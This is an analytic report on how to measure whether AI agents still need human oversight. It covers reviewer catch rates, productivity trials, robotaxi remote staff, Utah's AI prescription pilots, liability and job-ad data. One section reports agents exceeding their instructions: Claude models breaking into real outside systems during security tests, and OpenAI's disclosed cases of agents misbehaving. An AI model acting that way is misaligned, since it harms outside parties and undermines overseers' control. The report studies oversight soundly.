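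The mistakes were small but changed the result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In a later study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers tried three displays, and participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, which emphasizes the process.

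The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but employers who judge a review tool by how quickly and confidently their staff use it could still be misled.

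These tasks are also artificial. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use made-up checking exercises and indirect measures. Someone paying for the aquarium passes might check the sums more carefully than a volunteer would.

Checking less isn't always careless, however. *Counting the Bandages* works out how long a sensible reviewer should look. Suppose a draft has an error with probability q and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

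1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. Another minute of looking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above κ / (c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the reviewer should stop when that chance has fallen to 5/590, or 0.85%.

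In this model, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from an agent that errs in 10% of drafts, and will catch 92% of the errors. If the agent errs in only 1% of drafts, the reviewer should spend less than a minute and will catch 15%. The reviewer acts sensibly in both cases, and the share of drafts that still contain an error after review is the same, at 0.85%. A better agent speeds up the work but doesn't reduce this share, until the agent is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. A low catch rate is therefore a reason for concern only when the agent still makes many errors.

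The reviewer has to know how often the agent errs. If the agent in the example errs in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but errors get through ten times as often. After counting the time lost to those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Believing that the agent is ten times worse than it is wastes only about 7 minutes, so overestimating the error rate wastes much less time than underestimating it.

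The paper reports a test of this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the correct rate, it let none through. Human reviewers may react less strongly, but an employer who tells them that the new model is "nearly always right" should expect them to check less.

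### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. A seeded-error test estimates the reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in some deliverables and counting how many the reviewer finds. The sound deliverables in the same batch give the false correction rate, which is how often the reviewer changes something that was already right. The planted errors should be mixed in with ordinary work, because reviewers look harder when they know they are being tested. Someone then has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before the work goes out. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

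The result of such a test depends heavily on which errors the testers plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, so a test without omissions would have made the reviewers look better. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the scores don't show how much sound work the systems would have flagged, and a reviewer that objected to every sentence might have scored 100.

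Detection also depends on the severity of the error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. The best systems found 82% and 84% of them, respectively, but three of the stronger ones found only 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two systems built specifically to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in that field.

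Both papers test AI reviewers, the cheap alternative that a human reviewer has to improve on. Suppose AI reviewers find 14 of an agent's 20 errors and a person checking the same work finds 12. The person may have found all 6 of the remaining errors or none of them. An employer can measure what the person adds by running the AI reviewers first and then counting how many of the remaining errors the person catches. Litvak's results suggest paying particular attention to omissions, since a person who knows the job may notice that something is missing even when everything on the page is correct.

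A firm that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people review the same work independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests they found about half of all the errors. That puts the total at about 20, of which the two reviewers found 16. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as Litvak's AI systems did with those seven omissions.

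### How much time supervision takes

The best-known evidence on the time involved is METR's randomized trial from 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would speed them up.

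This trial had no AI-only group either, but it shows that people can spend more time instructing an AI and waiting for, reading and repairing its work than it saves them. The widely cited slowdown figure depends on how one averages the tasks. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyzed the data and got 19% with one method and 24% with another. Because each task was done only once, the share of tasks that AI made faster could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

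The slowdown is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

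METR regards its new figures as unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI for half of their tasks, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases in which AI saves the most time.

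METR's next attempt, the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), gave everyone the same task, so nobody could withhold any tasks from the study. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. A better model can save a lot of human attention even when a person stays involved throughout. The experiment compares two models, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 4.4 hours was necessary.

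Review time limits how much an employer can save by using AI for office work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said AI models could do the benchmark's tasks about 100 times faster than experts. But the GDPval paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 for GPT-5 when an expert reviews each result and redoes the ones that fail. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6, even if GPT-5 never failed. Checking a result takes about 28% as long as producing it by hand, or around two hours for an average seven-hour task. Newer models fail less often, which reduces rework, but the limit stays at 3.6 until experts check faster or stop checking every result.

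### Why review becomes the bottleneck

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that code review used to keep up with code writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. People read no faster now, but an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

A hypothetical team of five engineers has 200 working hours a week. Writing a software change by hand takes nine hours and reviewing it takes one, so the team completes 20 changes a week and spends a tenth of its time on review. If agents cut the writing to one hour of human time, the team can complete 100 changes a week but spends half its time on review. If the writing takes no human time, the engineers spend all their time on review and can complete at most 200 changes a week. Faster agents would not raise that limit. If review takes two hours instead of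 one because there is no author on the team to explain the code, the limit drops to 100.

Delays grow well before the reviewers reach that limit. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, where work arrives at random and some reviews take longer than others, a change waits on average for the length of one review if the reviewer is busy half the time. The average wait rises to nine review lengths if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to nineteen at 95%. A slight increase in an agent's output can therefore make every change arrive much later.

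Work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang from May 2026 suggests this happens in practice. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, it shows that large productivity gains on individual tasks may translate only imperfectly into finished output, because the human steps that follow remain bottlenecks. Osmani's response is to have coding agents sort through incoming changes before he looks at them.

A firm that requires human review can have a long queue even if the review is unnecessary. Letting a random sample of low-risk changes skip the queue would test whether review is needed. Without such a test, reviewers under pressure to clear the queue may spend less time on each change, whether or not the agent has improved.

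### Agent hours and human attention

If agents need less supervision, each hour a person spends supervising should cover more hours of agent work. The published figures on agent activity don't measure this ratio, though they may appear to, because they leave out the time people spend supervising.

In its September report, OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of agents running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but OpenAI counted running time, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly points out that the figure doesn't measure productivity in human terms. It would rise if the agents became slower,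 as would the length of Claude Code's turns.

The human side of OpenAI's ratio includes everything researchers do, such as meetings and planning, so 3.1 is a minimum for the supervision ratio. The ratio is 3.1 if a researcher spends all eight hours of the day on agents, 6.2 if the researcher spends four hours on them, and 24.8 if the researcher spends one.

In their paper on Codex, Johnston and colleagues also count how many agents people run at once. More than 10% of users run three or more at some point in a week. Users are grouped by their weekly peak, and agents count as simultaneous if they overlap for more than 30 seconds, so someone who ran three agents for a minute is in the same group as someone who ran three all week. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once in the week studied. Inside the company, 28.6% ran five or more.

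The top 1% of OpenAI's employees had agents running for about 71 hours or more in an average day, compared with 2.5 hours for the median employee. No one can give each of those 71 hours full attention, but the data don't show whether these employees read the results carefully, skimmed them or left some unread.

An hour of checking can also be less effective when a person divides it among several agents. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents at once. Tired reviewers probably catch fewer errors, so a firm that raises its supervision ratio might also lower its catch rate.

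To calculate a proper supervision ratio, researchers need to record the time people spend writing instructions, answering questions, watching the agent, and reading and repairing its work. This time is harder to record than the agent's running time. Some developers in METR's second experiment had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR's pilot shows that researchers can at least design a study around active human time.

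Even an accurate ratio measures only how thinly people spread their attention. A firm that stopped checking altogether would have a very high ratio. A rising ratio is evidence that agents need less oversight if audits independent of the people who supervised the work show that the share of errors getting through has not risen.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Human supervision of robotaxis is hard to measure. No one drives the car, either from inside or remotely, but the company keeps people on duty around the clock to help it.

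Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They don't monitor the cars continuously. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request, and an assistant gives advice that the car can accept or reject. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training. The trucking company Aurora likewise told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its assistants provide context when a truck requests it and don't operate the vehicle.

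Waymo's figures imply about 43 vehicles per assistant, including parked cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, around 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant. At over 400,000 rides a week, each ride uses at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time.

None of this shows how often the cars need help. If each request takes a minute, assistants who are busy half the time handle nearly one request per ride, and assistants who are busy 5% of the time handle about one for every eleven rides. Either rate is possible with 70 people on duty, because a company also needs staff for the busiest moments and for emergencies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is based on letters to seven companies and reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their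 remote staff step in.

Remote staff can also make things worse. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. If the car would otherwise have waited, the assistant's input was a false correction. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car followed it.

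Whether a robotaxi needs remote staff depends on what they are supposed to prevent. Several companies told the senator's office that a car that can't reach its remote staff in time is designed to stop safely, typically at the side of the road. If that works reliably, removing the staff would strand passengers and block lanes but cause few crashes. The taxi service would still need people to get every passenger to the destination. To measure that need, the companies would have to publish the number of help requests per thousand rides, how long each request takes, and how many of those rides would have failed without an answer.

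## Rare costly errors, legal duties and trust

An agent that almost never fails may still need oversight if one of its rare failures could seriously injure someone or ruin a company. Employers may also oversee an agent that doesn't need it because a law requires it, they fear a lawsuit, or nobody trusts the agent yet. A person signs off on the work in all of these cases, so an observer can't tell the reason for oversight from the sign-off alone. A longer record of good work can reduce doubts about rare errors and win people's trust, but it doesn't remove a legal duty.

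### What a flawless record proves

In a pilot in Utah, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different schedule, in which two physicians must approve each early prescription and the last stage requires only a monthly audit of at least 10%.

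Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong in the first two stages. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much that would prove. If the system makes an error on each prescription with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of n prescriptions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

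(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

With one prescription per patient, finding no errors in 100 patients gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, and finding none in 500 gives about 0.6%. Whether either bound is low enough depends on how large a loss an error causes. The table shows the average loss per prescription if the true error rate equaled the bound.

| Prescriptions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Average loss if an error costs $500 | Average loss if an error costs $1 million |
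|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $15 | $30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | $3 | $6,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 cents | $100 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 cent | $20 |

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every error. If each error costs $500, 100 flawless prescriptions are enough to show that review isn't worth the money. If each error costs $1 million, it takes 150,000 flawless prescriptions to show this. The system's true error rate may be far below the upper bound, but 500 prescriptions aren't enough to show that.

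Utah deals with this mainly by limiting the harm an error can do. Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away minors and anyone who has severe acne, is pregnant or is breastfeeding. These limits justify light review better than a few hundred prescriptions without an error could.

### Where the rule of three can mislead

The bound applies to future work only if that work resembles the work already recorded. Utah's older pilot, with Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the first five months, physicians judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and co-CEO Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned system would approve some cases that the old one passed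 to a doctor. Its error rate could be higher, so the count should restart from zero.

The state has already fixed one such problem. Doctronic's system could originally qualify for the second phase, in which renewals need no prior approval, after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications. If 250 flawless renewals were spread evenly over ten groups, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% overall but 12% for any single group, because each group would have only 25 renewals.

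The same arithmetic applies to the acne pilot's most important safety standard. To leave the first stage, the system must have missed no "hard stops", the automatic rules that keep it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop count as trials. If 25 of 500 patients should, a perfect record is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 12%. Testers can lower that limit considerably by running thousands of invented patients through the rules, but this would not cover a real patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

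Reviewers miss errors too. If a physician notices only 60% of them, 500 apparently flawless prescriptions give a bound of 1%, not 0.6%.

In practice, reviewers don't always agree with the system. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and the state requires at least 95% agreement. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 9%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter thresholds for a psychiatric refill pilot, requiring more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system with nine disagreements in those 1,000 would pass, though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.6%.

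Doctors disagree with each other, so a disagreement with an AI system isn't necessarily an error. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed among themselves. They initially agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. A second physician then reviewed the disputed ones, which raised the share that at least one physician agreed with to 97%. The 97% figure favors the system because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate.

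After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But because a clinician still had to authorize every request, the absence of serious incidents reflects the work of both the system and the doctors, and the disagreements are better evidence of what the system would do alone.

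Random audits are also poor at finding rare errors. If a system makes one serious error a month and physicians audit 10% of its prescriptions, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that a year of audits will miss all twelve errors. So the most useful part of Utah's final stage may be the rule that physicians must immediately review any case where a patient reports harm. A severe event also suspends the system's autonomy and brings back full physician review.

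### How often agents exceed their instructions

AI companies' own incident reports provide other evidence of rare, serious failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

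These reports show that such failures happen, but calculating how often also requires the number of comparable runs, and the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted as comparable. Suppose a company ran 100,000 security tests, 200 of them with an accidental internet connection, and agents broke into outside systems in four. That is 0.004% of all the tests but 2% of those in which a break-in was possible. The 2% is more relevant to an employer whose agents are always online, although it may not apply directly because those agents presumably aren't doing security tests. Both figures are minimums, because a company can report only the incidents it discovers.

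Even a high rate wouldn't show that a person must approve each action. In the Anthropic cases, properly disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented the break-ins without requiring any human attention.

### When the law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

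Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company that checks every output can't simply cite it as the reason. The oversight duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Companies may be preparing for Article 14, but it doesn't yet require them to oversee their AI systems.

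Professional licensing is an older source of legal duties. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that only licensed professionals may make clinical judgments and prescribe medication, and that Utah relaxes this rule through agreements with individual companies. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements, so it is still unclear whether Nolla's system needs federal clearance as a medical device.

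Even with the rule relaxed, every prescription in the pilots goes out under a licensed physician's name, including those no physician has reviewed, so the name isn't evidence of review.

A legal duty of oversight may itself be evidence of risk, since lawmakers often impose such duties because people have been hurt. This is the best argument for the position of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wrote to the state in April to defend physicians' authorization of refills and call for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. A renewal can be the only time a doctor asks whether a patient still needs a drug or has developed side effects. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every case in the first phase and scoring disagreements for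 risk.

The board's argument is stronger about how much harm errors do than about how often they happen. The people who wrote the prescribing rules knew that the wrong drug can kill, which is still true, but they knew nothing about how often an AI system would choose the wrong one. In the earlier inequality, a licensing rule is therefore evidence about the loss from an error, L, but hardly any about the agent's error rate, e₀. Utah has since stopped letting Doctronic's system renew flecainide, a drug that treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Doctors already knew about that danger, which a few hundred uneventful renewals might never have revealed.

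### Liability

An employer may also keep a reviewer because it would have to pay for the agent's mistakes. This is often a good reason, since liability makes the employer count losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. In the earlier example, a $20 review cut the error rate from 10% to 4%. When an error cost $500, the review saved an average of 0.06 × $500 = $30, so it was worthwhile. If customers bore half of that loss, the review would save the employer only 0.06 × $250 = $15, and the employer would drop it.

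Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's output. Companies in the pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or set aside their own money for claims.

But liability can also give an employer a reason to keep a reviewer who prevents no errors. Suppose a court would award $1,000 for an error that nobody had checked for, but only $500 for one that a reviewer had missed, because the employer had taken some care. If 5% of jobs end in an error with or without review, the reviewer reduces expected damages by 0.05 × $500 = $25 per job and costs $20. The employer gains $5 per job by keeping the reviewer, while customers who suffer an error receive less. The agent doesn't need this oversight, because the results would be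 just as good without it.

### Distrust

For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. But 63% "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot", and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems.

Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, describes the same 63% as rarely or never letting agents complete tasks without human intervention. A developer who lets an agent work all night and reviews the code in the morning might fit one description but not the other. It is also unclear whether the 63% refers to all respondents or only to those who use agents. If it refers to all respondents and the 41% who don't use agents count as "never", only 22% of respondents use agents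 and keep them off autopilot, which is 37% of the 59% who use agents.

Many companies wouldn't let even a trusted employee change a live system without approval, so blocking agents' unapproved changes isn't good evidence of distrust. Respondents' stated concerns are more direct evidence. Salivio reports that 82% worried about agents' accuracy and 77% about security and privacy. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47% in a year, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%. This would be expected if trust grows as agents perform better, though the people who answered may also have changed.

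Some distrust is reasonable even when the agent is good. In the $500 example, review was no longer worth its cost once the agent was right 92% of the time. By the rule of three, a user with no other evidence needs to see about 38 flawless tasks (3 ÷ 0.08) to be confident that the error rate is below 8%. A user who still checks everything after ten good results is being careful, but one who does so after 1,000 similar tasks probably has another reason, or is giving the agent less freedom than it could handle, as Anthropic suspects many users do. Users who switch to a new model every few months may never build up a long record with any of them.

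### Telling the reasons apart

Each reason for supervising an agent leads to different predictions about when an employer would stop.

| Reason for the oversight | If the legal duty ends | If the agent builds a longer clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Rare severe harm | It continues | It stops only after a very long record |
| Legal duty | It stops | It continues |
| Liability | It continues unless damages change too | It shrinks as expected damages fall |
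| Distrust | It continues | It fades as people see the results |

Employers usually have several reasons for keeping human review, so a good test changes one and holds the others constant. For example, researchers could compare similar tasks with different legal duties. The EU's AI Act classes AI that prices life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not AI that prices their car insurance. Researchers could record how much human review each gets before and after December 2, 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to apply. If review of life insurance prices increases then and review of car insurance prices doesn't, the duty is the likely cause. Comparing the change in pricing errors would then show whether the extra review was useful.

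Existing data allow only cruder comparisons. In Stack Overflow's survey, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and financial services. Stricter regulation of banks may explain some of that gap, but the two kinds of firm differ in many other ways, and the figures don't measure how closely people supervise agents.

Utah offers a chance to see what happens when a state relaxes a duty to review. Dinsmore reports that Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, which would cover two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour. The company therefore has a strong incentive to review no more than the state requires. If it kept checking half its renewals when it had to check only a tenth, that would be good evidence that it saw a real risk, or at least a risk of being sued. If it checked exactly a tenth, the duty would probably be the main reason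 for the remaining review.

That would still not show whether patients were worse off with less review. The state could test this by randomly assigning some second-stage acne patients to approval beforehand and the rest to review afterwards, then comparing their results. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% in the share of patients with side effects would take about 435 patients in each group. The second stage has 500 patients in total, which is too few to detect that difference and far too few to detect rare harms.

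Utah's choice of pilots limits what it can learn about other work. The state says it becomes less willing to test a use as the potential harm grows and becomes harder to undo, so it will tend to lift duties where oversight is least needed. If physician review turns out to be unnecessary for acne cream, Utah will have learned little about whether chemotherapy needs it.

Insurance prices could help measure a human reviewer's value where trials are too small. To price cover for the same agent with and without a reviewer, an insurer would have to estimate how much the reviewer reduced claims. If cover cost $3 more per task without the reviewer, and the reviewer cost $20 per task, the insurer's estimate would imply that the reviewer wasn't worth the money. If courts treated unsupervised errors more harshly, cover without a reviewer could cost more even if the reviewer caught no errors.

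No insurer appears to have published such a pair of prices. According to IT Brief, Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system. An insurer was therefore willing to take on the risk on some terms, but without the premium and conditions we can't tell how large it thought the risk was. Early prices would also be partly guesswork, since insurers have few claims to learn from. The conditions may be more informative than the premium, because if an insurer covers an agent only when a person reviews its work, that requirement is itself a reason for the oversight.

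## Hiring for skill with AI

Employers increasingly hire for AI proficiency, which is skill in using, directing or checking AI systems rather than building them. In the UK, 9.4% of job ads mentioned AI by late June 2026, up from about 2% in 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. Figures like this might seem to show that agents still need human oversight. On this argument, employers pay for AI proficiency because someone has to direct and check the AI, and they wouldn't if agents could work alone. Agents would therefore need oversight for as long as employers keep hiring for the skill.

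When firms hire people for their skill with AI, there is some reason to think that AI agents still need human oversight, because the firms are paying salaries rather than just announcing that they keep a human in the loop. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the new employees do, which job ads usually leave unclear.

### Building, using and checking AI

Employers who mention AI in a job ad may want different things. The table gives an invented example of each and how demand for it would probably change if agents could work alone.

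| What the employer wants | Example | If agents could work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Train and deploy machine learning models | Demand could continue, since someone may still have to build the agents |
| Using AI | Draft marketing copy with a chatbot | Demand would shrink wherever an agent took over the whole task |
| Directing or checking agents | Assign work to coding agents and review their changes | Demand would mostly disappear |

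Only job ads for directing or checking AI agents bear directly on oversight, and published counts of ads that mention AI rarely separate them out. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research team of the job site Indeed, has made one of the most careful attempts to find out what employers mean when they mention AI. It searched several hundred thousand US ads from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 AI-related keywords. It then used a topic model, a program that groups similar passages of text, to sort the words around each mention.

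Of the ads that mentioned AI, 52% concerned building AI or using it directly, and the analysis doesn't separate the two. In 13.6%, the employer was describing its own use of AI in recruiting. That was true of 95% of the AI mentions in ads for food preparation jobs, so the count of AI-related jobs includes cooking jobs at restaurants that screen applicants with a chatbot. About a quarter of the ads gave no clear context, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". None of the categories covers directing or checking agents. Some ads for that work may be among the 52% or the quarter without clear context, but the analysis doesn't show how many.

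The closest thing to a count of jobs checking AI comes from the Australian job site SEEK, which tracks mentions of AI ethics and governance. These rose 159.6% in the year to September 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*. Mentions of agentic AI rose 220.7% in the year to October, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. Both figures started from a small base, and they are at best a hint that employers want more people to check AI. A governance specialist may write company policies and prepare for new laws without ever looking at an agent's work, and an employer who mentions agents may want someone to build them.

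### How researchers count the ads

Most counts of AI jobs rely on a list of keywords. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* uses figures from Lightcast, a company that collects online job ads. Lightcast counts an ad as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill from a broad list that includes machine learning and AI governance. The company updates the list every year, so unless it also recounts earlier years, the share can rise simply because the list has grown.

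Estimates of how many job ads mention AI vary widely. For the US, *Pay and Beyond* (2025) counts online ads that request AI skills, while Indeed counts any ad with an AI-related keyword (Indeed Hiring Lab, *US Labor Market Snapshot*, 2026). For Australia, ChannelLife Australia reports Indeed's figure, and SEEK publishes its own.

| Country | Source | Date | Share of job ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Pay and Beyond* | End of 2025 | Nearly 3.5% |
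| United States | Indeed Hiring Lab | End of 2025 | 4.2% |
| United States | Indeed Hiring Lab | April 2026 | 5.4% |
| Canada | Indeed Hiring Lab | 2025 | 6% |
| United Kingdom | The Decoder, from Indeed's data | June 2026 | 9.4% |
| Australia | ChannelLife Australia, from Indeed's data | February 2026 | 6.2% |
| Australia | SEEK | March 2026 | Under 2% |

The two Australian figures are a month apart, and one is more than three times the other. The sites carry different ads and may define an AI mention differently, so comparing their shares makes little sense. Following one source over time is safer, and every series here that covers more than one date shows a clear rise.

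A rise in job ads that mention AI may have little to do with skills. Since January 1, 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in their job ads whether they use AI to screen applicants. In July, Wilson (2026) reported in *Ontario* that the share of the province's ads mentioning AI had tripled. Some of the new mentions are probably these disclosures, which have nothing to do with the work the employee will do.

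AI may also change how employers write job ads. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) finds that firms with more AI capability list more skills in their ads, though the effect is tiny. A more serious problem is that AI makes ads cheaper to produce, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite research suggesting that this leads employers to advertise more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Only payroll or hiring records show whether an employer hired someone.

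A classifier, such as an AI model that reads each ad in full, could pick out the jobs that involve checking agents. But such jobs are probably rare, which makes them hard to count this way. Suppose 50 of 10,000 ads are for people to direct or check agents. A classifier that recognizes 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 45 ads correctly and about 100 incorrectly, overstating the demand nearly threefold. Researchers could correct for this by reading a random sample of the flagged ads and a larger sample of the others.

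### Changes in the mix of jobs

The overall share of ads that mention AI can rise for two reasons. Employers may mention AI more often in ads for a given occupation, or they may advertise more jobs in occupations where they already mentioned it often. If wⱼ is occupation j's share of all ads and sⱼ is the share of its ads that mention AI, the overall share is

S = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ,

and its change over time is

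ΔS = Σ w̄ⱼ × Δsⱼ + Σ s̄ⱼ × Δwⱼ,

where a bar marks the average of the first and last periods. The first sum is the change within occupations, and the second is the change in the mix.

Suppose software jobs make up 10% of job ads, and 40% of software ads mention AI, compared with 2% of other ads. Overall, 5.8% of ads mention AI. If a boom in software hiring raises software jobs to 20% of ads, the overall share mentioning AI rises to 9.6%, entirely because the mix of jobs has changed and not because employers in either group mention AI more often.

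Most of the recent growth probably comes from within occupations. ChannelLife reports that in almost half of Australian occupations, more than 5% of job ads mentioned AI in February 2026, compared with about a third of occupations a year earlier. In the UK, the share of ads mentioning AI rose even as hiring fell across many knowledge-work sectors. Those sectors tend to mention AI most, so the fall in hiring should have held the overall share down. But most of Australia's AI ads came from a small number of employers, so policy changes at a few large firms could account for much of the increase there.

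Singapore's skills agency examined more than 300,000 job ads a year and found that about 60% of those mentioning AI in 2025 were for non-tech roles, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). This shows that demand extends well beyond programmers, though AI may still matter more in some jobs than in others. For example, if 90% of all ads were for non-tech roles, a tech ad would be six times as likely as a non-tech ad to mention AI.

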